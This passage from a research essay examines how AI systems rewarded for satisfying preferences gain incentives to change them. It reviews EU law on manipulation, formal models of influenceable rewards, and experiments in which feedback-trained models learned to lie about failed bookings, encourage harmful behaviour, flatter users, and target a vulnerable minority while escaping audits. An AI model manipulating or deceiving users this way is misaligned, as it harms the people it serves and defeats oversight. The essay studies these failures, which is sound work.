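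On this view, even the assistant that never exploited her tiredness might be manipulative. Suppose its developer trained it to produce whatever had changed other users' minds. It would then choose arguments because they work, and would use sound ones only by luck. This worry is realistic, because in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, messages with more factual claims tended to shift people's views more, whether or not the claims were accurate. Training for persuasion alone would therefore do little to select for accurate claims. However, the translator can't apply Klenk's test, because two assistants could send her the same messages and only one be manipulative. To find out which, she would need to know how their developers had trained them.

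None of these definitions directly covers the assistant's persistence. A friend who wanted the translator to work less would raise it a few times and then give up or get bored. Software can return to the subject on three hundred evenings without tiring, while she has to find the energy to disagree each time. Ammann's criterion handles this better than the definitions of manipulation because it depends on whether she can stop the process. That means being able to end the campaign for good, not just that evening's conversation.

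She would also need to know who wanted the campaign. If a company that sells leisure subscriptions had paid for it, an assistant that disclosed its methods but not the payment would still be hiding something important from her.

### What European law forbids

Susser and colleagues define manipulation by its effect on decisions, and Benn and Lazar by its aim of changing behaviour. The European Union's AI Act, whose ban on some manipulative AI has applied since February 2025, has a similar focus. Under the text that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, nobody may sell, deploy or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

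- It uses subliminal techniques that work beyond a person's consciousness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- Its objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It thereby causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

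The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur confirms in *Prohibited practices* that the ban applies only to systems that meet all of the conditions.

The ban is broader than the one the European Commission first proposed, which covered subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people. *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, by Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, examined that earlier draft. The final text lists manipulative techniques separately from subliminal ones, so it appears to recognize that people can see some forms of manipulation. This is closer to Benn and Lazar's view than to that of Susser and colleagues.

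The word "purposefully" is harder to apply to software. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a comment on the Parliament's June 2023 draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) recommend judging purpose by behaviour. Under the definition they adopt, an AI system aims at an outcome if it could have acted differently, can detect when the outcome occurs, predicts that its action will bring the outcome about, and benefits from it. An assistant that scored better whenever the translator spent less time working, and that chose its evenings accordingly, could meet this definition even if nobody at the company had planned it.

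They also define an informed decision, partly as one free of manipulation. That is circular in a law that identifies harmful manipulation partly by whether it impairs informed decisions. A court would get more help from their other requirements, which are that the person understands the decision, has accurate information, and knows how the AI system is influencing her.

Even the assistant that exploits the translator's tiredness might be lawful. A regulator would have to show that the translator made a decision she would not otherwise have made, such as turning down a teaching post, and that significant harm was at least likely. If she lost a year's income and later regretted it, that might be enough. If she only came to love her Fridays, there may be no such decision. Whether the change harmed her would also depend on which of her preferences the regulator used to judge it. The Future of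 Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban's underlying goal as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions. But the harm condition means that the Act allows some loss of autonomy if it neither causes significant harm nor is likely to.

Franklin and colleagues propose extending the ban to systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort people's preferences. They argue that a system could otherwise distort preferences now and avoid the ban because the resulting harmful behaviour comes much later. If the translator's assistant taught her to dislike work this year, she might let her teaching certificate lapse three years later, when nobody would connect the lapse to the assistant.

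The final text doesn't require the behaviour to follow quickly, so this gap may be more a problem of proof than of wording. A lawyer could argue that the assistant's techniques led to the lapsed certificate, but that would be very hard to prove. The extension would matter most where someone's preferences change and no harmful decision ever follows.

It would also need a narrower definition. Franklin and colleagues count as a preference any mental process, conscious or not, that makes someone like or dislike something. Music recommendations, restaurant reviews and language courses all affect preferences in this sense. The words "manipulate or distort" would have to separate the harmful cases from the rest, and philosophers disagree about what "manipulate" means. "Distort" is also difficult, because it implies that the person would otherwise have had an undistorted preference. A court can ask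 what the translator would probably have decided on a particular day, but nobody can say with much confidence what she would have wanted after five years without her assistant.

So far the law has not moved in this direction. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* keep distorted behaviour as one of the main components of the ban. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 added two prohibitions to the same article, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and they apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

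If lawmakers did take up the proposal, a regulator might not need to prove what any one person would otherwise have wanted. It could require companies to run randomised trials like the one by Kirk and colleagues, which could show whether a feature of an assistant had changed people's preferences. The regulator would still have to decide whether the feature had done so by manipulation.

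## What happens when an AI system is rewarded for satisfying preferences it can change?

A company can build a manipulative assistant without anyone intending to. Suppose the translator rates each day out of 10, and the developer trains her assistant to maximise those ratings. The assistant could raise them by finding her better students, or by getting her to expect less of the students she has. If lowering her expectations is easier, training will tend to favour it. The developer has then created an influence incentive, which means that the system's best way to score well includes changing people's preferences.

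### Early warnings

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, called this problem "corrupting the reward generator". He thought that no set of rules could adequately describe human values, so AI systems should learn them statistically from people. But a system whose reward comes from people can get more reward by changing them. Hibbard proposed evaluating what happens at one time from the perspective of people at a different time. For example, the assistant might judge the translator's life in five years by what she values today. It would then gain nothing by making her easier to please, but it would also give no weight to changes she was glad of, such as coming to love teaching.

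The computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed the problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. According to a reader's review, *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, Russell asks whether it could ever make sense for someone who prefers A to B to choose to prefer B. It sometimes could, for example if someone dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A blanket ban on changing preferences would therefore rule out some changes that people want.

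Russell proposed building machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. The machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine could still have a reason to change people's preferences, since some are easier to realise than others. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell lists this among the open problems for his approach.

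He also believes that social media algorithms already do something similar. He writes that algorithms that maximise clicks learn to manipulate people so that their clicking becomes more predictable. His source is a magazine article he co-wrote, so this claim is better read as a hypothesis than as a finding.

### A model in which preferences can change

Russell also co-authored a careful analysis of the problem, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024). It starts from the Markov Decision Process (MDP), the standard model of an AI system that makes a series of decisions. An MDP consists of the states the world could be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over a given number of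 steps, called the planning horizon.

The reward function in an MDP never changes. In a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, it can change, and the system can change it. A DR-MDP has five parts, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- **S** is the set of states of the outside world, such as whether the translator has students this term.
- **Θ** (theta) is the set of cognitive states she could be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
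- **A** is the set of actions open to the AI system, such as suggesting that she keep Fridays free.
- **T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)** is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and she moves to cognitive state θ′, given where both are now and what the system does. Influence enters the model here, because the action a can affect θ′.
- **R_θ(s, a, s′)** is the rating she would give to a step if she were in cognitive state θ. There is one such function for each θ, so the same free Friday can have two different ratings.

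A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the person's ratings in every cognitive state they could reach. The designer then has to decide which state's ratings count, and the mathematics doesn't settle this. Treating the person's cognitive state as one more fact about the world doesn't help, because someone still has to choose which state's ratings to use at each step.

The definition of a cognitive state is broad enough to include beliefs and moods as well as preferences. If the translator rates free Fridays more highly because she has learned that her pension is secure, her θ has changed, just as it would if the assistant had flattered her into liking them. Carroll and colleagues accept this because current methods for inferring what people want from how they behave can't separate the three. The model can therefore show that a system has an incentive to influence someone,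 but not whether it would do so through good information or through deception.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example is Bob, who doesn't believe in conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can either do nothing or show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If the system later does nothing, he goes back to his natural state. He rates the two actions as follows:

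| | System does nothing | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

It is unclear what the system should do in this example. Bob in his natural state wants it never to show him this material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but once he is a conspiracy theorist he wants it always to show him the material.

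Suppose the designer adds up the ratings that Bob gives at each step, in whatever state he is in at the time. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob is still in his natural state when the system shows it to him. Each later one scores +100. The totals are:

| Number of steps | Never influence Bob | Always influence Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
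| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob therefore increases the system's reward from the third step onward. The system has this incentive as long as its objective counts the ratings Bob gives after he is converted, even if converting him is not itself a goal.

The argument that the system has done Bob good, because he is unhappy once and happy from then on, assumes that a point from the conspiracy theorist is worth the same as a point from Bob in his natural state. That is as hard to establish as it was for the translator's two selves. Treating the points as equal also makes the ratings easy to game. Bob in his natural state could ask for his dislike to count for more as the number of steps grows, so that the system never gains by influencing him. The conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings, and the two could go on like this forever.

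Adding up ratings can even favour influence that the person rejects in every state. Carroll and colleagues give a set of numbers that would fit an assistant that flatters the translator:

| | No flattery | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Her ordinary mood | 5 | 0 |
| Her mood after flattery | 25 | 20 |

In either mood, she would rather the assistant didn't flatter her. But flattery puts her in a mood to rate the next evening 20 points higher. Over five evenings, an assistant that never flatters her scores 25, while one that flatters her on the first four scores 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85. Her preferences are clear, but the objective still leads the assistant to ignore them.

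### Eight ways to decide whose ratings count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and illustrate their differences with a second example, adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one wouldn't make him happy, and he has never pursued this ambition. An AI assistant could motivate him to write, but once he was living as a poet, he would hate it.

The table shows the best policy for each man under each objective when Bob starts in his natural state and the system plans at least three steps ahead. Where several policies tie, it shows the least desirable one.

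| Objective | Whose ratings count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converted | Left alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converted | Pushed into poetry |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
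| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not affect how they change | Left alone | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
| Privileged reward | Those of one cognitive state that the designer picks | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Those of every cognitive state the person could reach | Left alone | Left alone |

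**Real-time reward** adds up a person's ratings as they give them. A system with this objective converts Bob but not Derek, who would be unhappy at every step as a poet. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come closest to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

**Final reward** strengthens the incentive to influence people even more, because ratings from before the change don't count. One step is enough to make converting Bob worthwhile, because the conspiracy theorist would give that step 100, while Bob in his natural state would give doing nothing only 10. For Derek, the best policy keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then stops, so that he is ambitious again when he looks back and approves of all the poetry. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) resembles this objective because raters judge a response after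 reading it, so a response can raise its own rating by persuading them.

**Initial reward**, which is close to Hibbard's remedy, protects Bob only because he starts out in his natural state. If he were a conspiracy theorist when the system first learned his preferences, the highest-scoring policy would keep him one, and would convert him again if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Lock-in across a whole society is a larger problem of the same kind. Derek's case shows the opposite failure, in which serving someone's initial preferences changes them. The system makes him a poet because he wanted to be one, and keeps encouraging him even though he now rates every step at −10.

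**Natural-shifts reward** scores the system by the preferences a person would have developed without it, which avoids some lock-in. If Bob would have lost interest in conspiracy theories anyway, the system will serve the preferences he would have grown into. But Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so the system still pushes him into poetry. This reward also gives the system no credit for helping someone change in a better way than she would have by herself.

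**Constrained real-time reward** counts ratings as people give them but forbids the system from influencing how their preferences change. This protects both men, but it would also rule out a good tutor or therapist, and in most of the paper's examples it leaves the system nothing to do.

**Myopic reward** gives the system no reason to plan for a later change in the person. The system leaves Bob alone, but it would keep showing him conspiracy theories if he already believed them. It pushes Derek into poetry because he welcomes the encouragement at the time.

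**Privileged reward** works if the designer picks the right cognitive state, such as Bob's natural one. But picking Derek's ambitious state makes him a miserable poet, and the objective doesn't specify which state to pick. Some proposals would pick a state nobody has been in, for example by using the preferences people would have if they knew more and thought faster.

**ParetoUD** is the most cautious of the eight. It allows a policy only if, in every cognitive state she could reach, the person would rate it at least as highly as having no system. This condition is called unambiguous desirability (UD). Among the policies that meet it, ParetoUD accepts one only if no other is rated higher in some state and lower in none. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, because converting him is terrible by his natural ratings.

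ParetoUD does allow some influence. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would rate staying stuck as the worst outcome whether still undecided, a cook or a teacher, so the system may encourage either career. The translator may have been in this position in her first bad year, when she was undecided between teaching and nursing. But the objective doesn't determine which career the assistant should encourage, and the assistant's choice could decide which person she becomes.

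Her changed ratings of work and leisure show how conservative the rule is. If she would have stayed in work without the assistant, the rule forbids it to lead her towards leisure, because her earlier self would object. The rule also forbids it to help her back to work if she would have drifted into leisure anyway, because her later self would object. Von Weizsäcker's condition favoured the status quo in the same way. What counts as the status quo matters a lot here, because other companies' AI systems may determine what her life would be like without this assistant.

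Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks causing unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use. This suggests to them that there may be no simple solution, but they don't prove it. Their tiny, deliberately awkward examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The model assumes that the designer knows every cognitive state a person could reach and how the person would move between them. Since the objectives fail even with this knowledge, learning more about people would not be enough to fix them.

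They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help friends through major changes in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. That is true, but a friend, unlike an AI system rewarded for satisfying preferences, usually isn't rewarded more when the other person becomes easier to please.

### Why changing the planning horizon doesn't solve the problem

Bob's system needed three steps to gain from influencing him, so a designer might hope to prevent such influence by making the system plan only one or two steps ahead. Some researchers have argued for short planning horizons, while others have given examples in which a one-step system still has an incentive to influence people, or in which a longer horizon removes that incentive.

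To settle which view is right, Carroll and colleagues first define a system as influencing someone if her preferences develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences people. The definition also covers a system that changes people as a side effect, without gaining anything from the change. In practice, the comparison is hard to make, and for a news feed it isn't even clear what doing nothing would mean.

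Their Theorem 1 explains why long horizons are risky. It covers cases with two cognitive states, in which actions have certain results and the person can't change back. Suppose that after the change, some policy earns a higher average rating per step in the long run than any policy could have earned without it. Then, if the planning horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person. Changing her may be costly, but the system bears that cost only once. The advantage, however small, grows with every step and eventually exceeds it. (Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to him, but the arithmetic works in the same way.)

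Short horizons prevent slow forms of influence, because a system that plans two steps ahead can't learn a strategy that takes twenty. But they don't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. For example, a misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less later, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead will avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon might also let the system learn to form habits that keep users coming back.

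The relationship can be more complicated still. In one of the paper's worked examples, doing nothing earns 1 point at each step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, as its appeal wears off. The totals are:

| Planning horizon | No influence | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 5 | 4 |
| 6 steps | 6 | 10 |
| 15 steps | 15 | 19 |
| 16 steps | 16 | 15 |

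The system gets more reward by influencing people's preferences only if it plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead. A designer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 to discourage such influence would therefore create an incentive for it.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video site's system appears to make one decision at a time, choosing each recommendation to maximise the predicted viewing time for the whole visit. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, if the company keeps retraining this system on the results, it ends up with the same policy as a system built to plan over the whole visit.

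### What happened when researchers trained such systems

The first tests used recommender systems. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell simulated users whose preferences changed over time. They used the users' past behaviour to infer those preferences and predict how they would change. Some of the same researchers later treated the study as evidence that systems trained on user feedback can have an incentive to influence people in harmful ways. But since the users were simulated, the study left open whether real recommender systems learn to do this. It was also a source of the natural-shifts objective.

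Language models have more ways to influence people than a list of recommendations does. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warned that systems trained with RLHF probably have an incentive to win their raters' approval by any means possible. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this idea in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training models on a thumbs up or thumbs down from the user instead of the judgments of paid raters. Companies have reasons to train on user feedback, since it costs them nothing and rewards what keeps users satisfied.

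They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations, and the researchers then trained the model towards replies with good ratings and away from replies with bad ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving, in four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy conversations, users who were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, gave good ratings to replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage the behaviour and even to advise on how to carry it out.
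- In travel bookings, the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In conversations about a risky choice, such as whether to try smoking, users were undecided. If they went ahead they had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users became much more likely to go ahead.
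- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, which fits the theoretical result that a short horizon doesn't remove the incentive. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became too unstable for them to learn whether longer planning made the manipulation worse. They found similar behaviour in the Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

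The researchers also tested a case that may be more realistic, in which most users in therapy were independent-minded and only a few tended to reward bad advice. Even when these few were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

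Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, improved the models' scores on standard tests but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking conversations it led to subtler manipulation. The model stopped lying about the booking and more often tried to discourage the user from taking the trip, which the second model was less likely to detect.

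In a further test, the researchers let a trained model write private reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This suggests that asking a system whether it acted in the user's interest would be a poor check. It doesn't prove that the model meant to manipulate anyone, because such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answers.

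These results support the claim that a system trained on people's approval may learn to influence that approval instead of earning it. They are weaker evidence that the system will learn to change people's preferences. In the therapy conversations, the model mostly served a bad desire that users already had, and in the booking conversations it hid a fact from them. The conversations about a risky choice come closest to Bob's case, because the model changed what users did in a way that made them rate it better afterwards. But Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up was unrealistic, and no simulated user had values that could develop over years.

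Real users seem to give the kind of feedback that caused the problem, as Sharma and colleagues found from users' ratings of Claude. Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment in which RLHF taught models to mislead human raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied misalignment that emerges when language models compete for an audience. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that a model can become misaligned even without feedback that rewards bad behaviour. One of its simulated users is an encouraging learner who gives only positive feedback and accepts refusals without objection. If that result holds, removing users who reward harmful replies would not make continuous training on feedback safe.

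### The same numbers with a happier story

Carroll and colleagues also describe a benign counterpart to Bob's case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise, which would energise her. When she is tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she rates being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired.

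These numbers are the same as Bob's. Optimizing real-time reward converts Bob and gets Diana to exercise, while ParetoUD leaves both of them as they are. Anyone who thinks the system should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone needs an objective that uses more than the structure of the model, because the numbers leave out that her change involves exercise and his involves believing things that are probably false. Even in Diana's case, it isn't clear that the trainer is right, since she may want to be left in peace.

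The proposal that people should adapt to advanced AI faces the same difficulty. Suppose a company gives an assistant to 10,000 people who have lost their trades. Five years later, most of them rate their lives at 8 out of 10 and say they no longer miss their old work. The assistant may have helped them find things worth wanting, or it may have lowered their expectations because people who expect little are easy to satisfy. Either could produce the same ratings, so the ratings alone can't show which happened. They are especially weak evidence if the company trained the assistant to raise them.

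An observer would learn more from what the company trained the assistant to maximise, what it said to people, and whether they had agreed beforehand to that kind of influence. DR-MDPs cannot directly represent such an agreement, because a person in the model rates the system's actions and not the change in herself. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that she can rate both. The model could then distinguish a case where Diana had hired the trainer to get her off the couch from one where Bob had never asked anyone to change his mind.

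## Can a society's values keep evolving for its members' good?

When the translator stopped caring about commissions, the culture around her hardly changed. Other people still admired literary translation, and an old colleague could have reminded her why she once loved it. If nearly everyone adapts the same way, the old standards may survive only in books, and a mistake becomes harder to notice. People might adopt values that are too simple, or settle on shared views they can no longer revise. Their culture might also stop depending on whether they live well.

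### Values simple enough for machines

Alignment researchers usually try to fit AI systems to complicated human values. *The message hidden within the pattern* argues that human values can also change to fit AI systems, by becoming simple enough for machines to satisfy. The paper calls this the reverse alignment problem and says it is already happening. It mentions software that turns people's feelings into something a computer can detect and track.

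Such software only simplifies a record of what people feel. Their values change only if they start to care about the simplified version, and *The message hidden within the pattern* draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen to explain how this happens. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a person who starts with values that are rich or still taking shape. She encounters an explicit version of them in her surroundings, usually simpler and often a number. Value capture occurs when she adopts that version without modifying it and it comes to dominate her decisions in that part of her life.

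Nguyen's main case comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the magazine *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, some concentrated on research, some on corporate law and some on serving poor communities, so applicants had to think about which kind they wanted. The rankings depended mostly on new students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates found jobs. A school that kept a different mission fell in the rankings and then lost donations and applicants, so most schools gave up their missions.

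The administrators may have valued the old missions as much as ever and just given in to pressure. But most applicants seemed to care about the rankings for their own sake. They assumed they should go to the "best" school, and never worked out what they wanted from a legal education. An applicant can use a ranking without being captured by it, though. Someone who wants to reform immigration law might look for a well-ranked school because it would give her influence, but turn down a higher-ranked one that taught less of what she needed.

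Nguyen thinks capture is harmful because people live better when they can adjust their values in response to experience. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to master ever harder routes, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He began to enjoy it once he aimed to climb elegant routes with control. People can't adjust an institution's score like this, because the score is useful to the institution only if it means the same thing everywhere. Consenting to the score doesn't solve the problem. Nguyen compares it to accepting a phone's licence agreement, which the user can take or leave but can't change.

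By this test, the translator was not captured when she came to love teaching, because she worked out what she valued in it by doing it. She would be captured if she judged her life by her students' average exam mark and kept doing so after the classes had become miserable for everyone. Having fewer or more modest wants is not itself a sign of capture.

A simpler value can also be worth adopting despite what it leaves out. To reduce carbon emissions or raise vaccination rates, very large numbers of people need a target they all understand. Nguyen sees much less to gain from a common standard for fitness, music or family life. He proposes "value federalism", in which societies set some values on the largest scale and leave others to communities or individuals. Even people who help set a shared target lose something. In a slightly fictionalised example, he and his colleagues in the humanities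 agreed to campaign for 5% more teaching posts. He would have liked to include creativity, but nobody could have tracked it from year to year.

The law school case shows that people adopt simplified values from institutions, but it involved a magazine, not AI, so it doesn't show that AI makes this more common. AI might even reduce the pressure to simplify. Administrators rely on grades partly because they can't read thousands of written reports, but a language model can. A college could then judge the translator's teaching by what her students wrote about it. But if every college used the same model, its criteria for good teaching could become the new standard, and teachers would find them harder to inspect than a formula.

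### Models that learn from people who learn from models

In reward lock-in, an AI system can keep one user's preferences as they were when it first learned them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how a whole population's views could become fixed. Developers train language models on what people write and prefer. People pick up views from the models, and developers then train new models on what those people write. Users may take a model's agreement as independent support for their opinions, even though the model partly learned those opinions from them.

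In their mathematical version, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, everyone takes a noisy measurement of their own. The people combine their measurements with the AI's latest estimate, and the AI combines its own with what the people report. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's report and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. The group is certain to miss the truth if

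(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which people's confidence is multiplied each time it passes to the AI and back. With 100 people and weights of 0.2, the factor is 4. After five round trips, the earliest reports count for about a thousand times their original weight, while people's own measurements have only added up one at a time, so new evidence comes in too slowly to correct an early error. With weights of 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so repeated reports lose influence with each round trip and everyone eventually finds the right answer.

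A large group seems to pass this threshold easily, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. Fact-checking also works against lock-in. The proof concerns beliefs about a fact, whereas there may be no true answer to a question such as how much paid work should matter to a society. The model is still relevant to such questions because it shows how people can become very sure of a shared view without any new reasons for it.

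To study opinions expressed in words, the researchers had 100 copies of a small language model play people with views taken from a debating forum on Reddit. The views covered four topics, including whether population decline would benefit the young. In every round, the simulated people consulted an authority, played by the same model, which had read all their opinions. On every topic, their opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. But the researchers had told them to consult the authority, presented it as an expert and given them no new evidence. The experiment shows that such a loop can push opinions to an extreme, but it gives little evidence of how often real people would enter one.

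Their evidence about real people comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. If the hypothesis is right, variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn downwards when a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one. On their main measure, they found:

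| Test | Variety of concepts |
|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 | Fell |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Rose |
| Change in trend at three version updates | Downward each time |
| Effect of updates on the heaviest users, allowing for other differences | Downward, but not statistically significant (p = .07) |

Other measures of variety gave less clear results for one of the three updates. In the analysis of heavy users, all six measures showed a drop, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

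The data also don't measure what people value. If users ask fewer questions about religion and more about elections, the concepts in their messages become less varied even if nobody's religion or politics has changed. A real loss of variety in values would not prove lock-in. Most societies have come to agree that slavery is wrong, and few people would want more variety on that question. Agreement is dangerous when objections and experience can no longer change it. Other forces may also protect minority views. In Bisin and Verdier's model, for example, minority parents make an extra effort to pass on their values.

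One reply to lock-in is to keep updating AI systems as people's values change. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that the researchers who founded the field of AI at Dartmouth College in 1956 had succeeded at once and built in the values of their time. If people had used that system as widely as they use language models now, it would have held back later moral change. Freedman proposes regularly collecting preferences from new people and giving them a say in the system's answers. This would free a society from the values of 1956, but if the new people had formed their views by talking to the system, it would still be learning from views it had shaped. Freedman's test did not cover this case, because it used simulated people from different centuries whom no AI system had influenced.

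### Cultures that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought.
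3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose much of this influence.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Harm in one part of society spreads to others, as when companies use their wealth to change laws.
6. People could end up permanently unable to command resources or influence what happens, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

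Culture is the case that matters most for changing values. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and practices as variants that compete to spread. Some, like a good recipe, spread because they help people. Others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses, but the harm they could do was limited because an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems create ideas and pass them on, an idea could spread widely even if no people were better off because of it.

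Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it spread only because people were fascinated by it. The example shows only that a cultural pattern can survive partly because machines reproduce it easily.

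People might enjoy their culture more than ever while losing influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have new tools and wider audiences but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

One objection is that a society's dependence on its people never protected them much. Slave societies depended on enslaved people's labour for centuries, which gave slaveholders a reason to keep them alive and working but not to free them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the old safeguards were imperfect but claim that harm could go further without them. A long history of bad but survivable cultures is consistent with that claim.

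Governments might also help, for example by taxing AI companies and supporting people who lose their work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this shifts the burden onto the state. A government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them, as in some countries funded by oil revenue, and citizens who depend on its payments have less power to object. This is a good reason to protect people's political rights before they need the payments, but it doesn't show that redistribution would fail. People without an income would have even less power.

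*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. But AI depends on chip factories, power stations and political stability. A society that treated its members badly enough might be unable to maintain these, which would slow people's loss of influence or give them a chance to reverse it.

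Using what people want as the standard also has a problem. Kulveit and colleagues call a society aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, and acknowledge that culture shapes those wants. If an AI-run culture taught everyone to want what it provided, the society would count as perfectly aligned. They reply that we can still study how a culture affects people's welfare. But that requires a standard of welfare that doesn't come from the same culture. It may be easier to agree on whether people could still change the culture if they came to dislike it.

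### Would selection favour AI that helps people?

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use an evolutionary model to study when AI's dependence on people would favour behaviour that benefits people. In the model, families of AI systems compete, and those that gain more copies become more common, though they need not intend this. Each copy either spends all its resources on making more copies or performs a service for people, which uses up a fraction c of the resources it could have spent on copying. The evolving trait is f, the share of a family's copies that help people.

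In each generation there is a probability p of a failure that hits the whole family, such as a fault in software that every copy shares. People then restore copies that have helped them with probability s, and other copies with probability 1 − s. The family may also be able to repair itself, with a capacity h_A compared with people's capacity h_H. If people offer no other reward, selection favours

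f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

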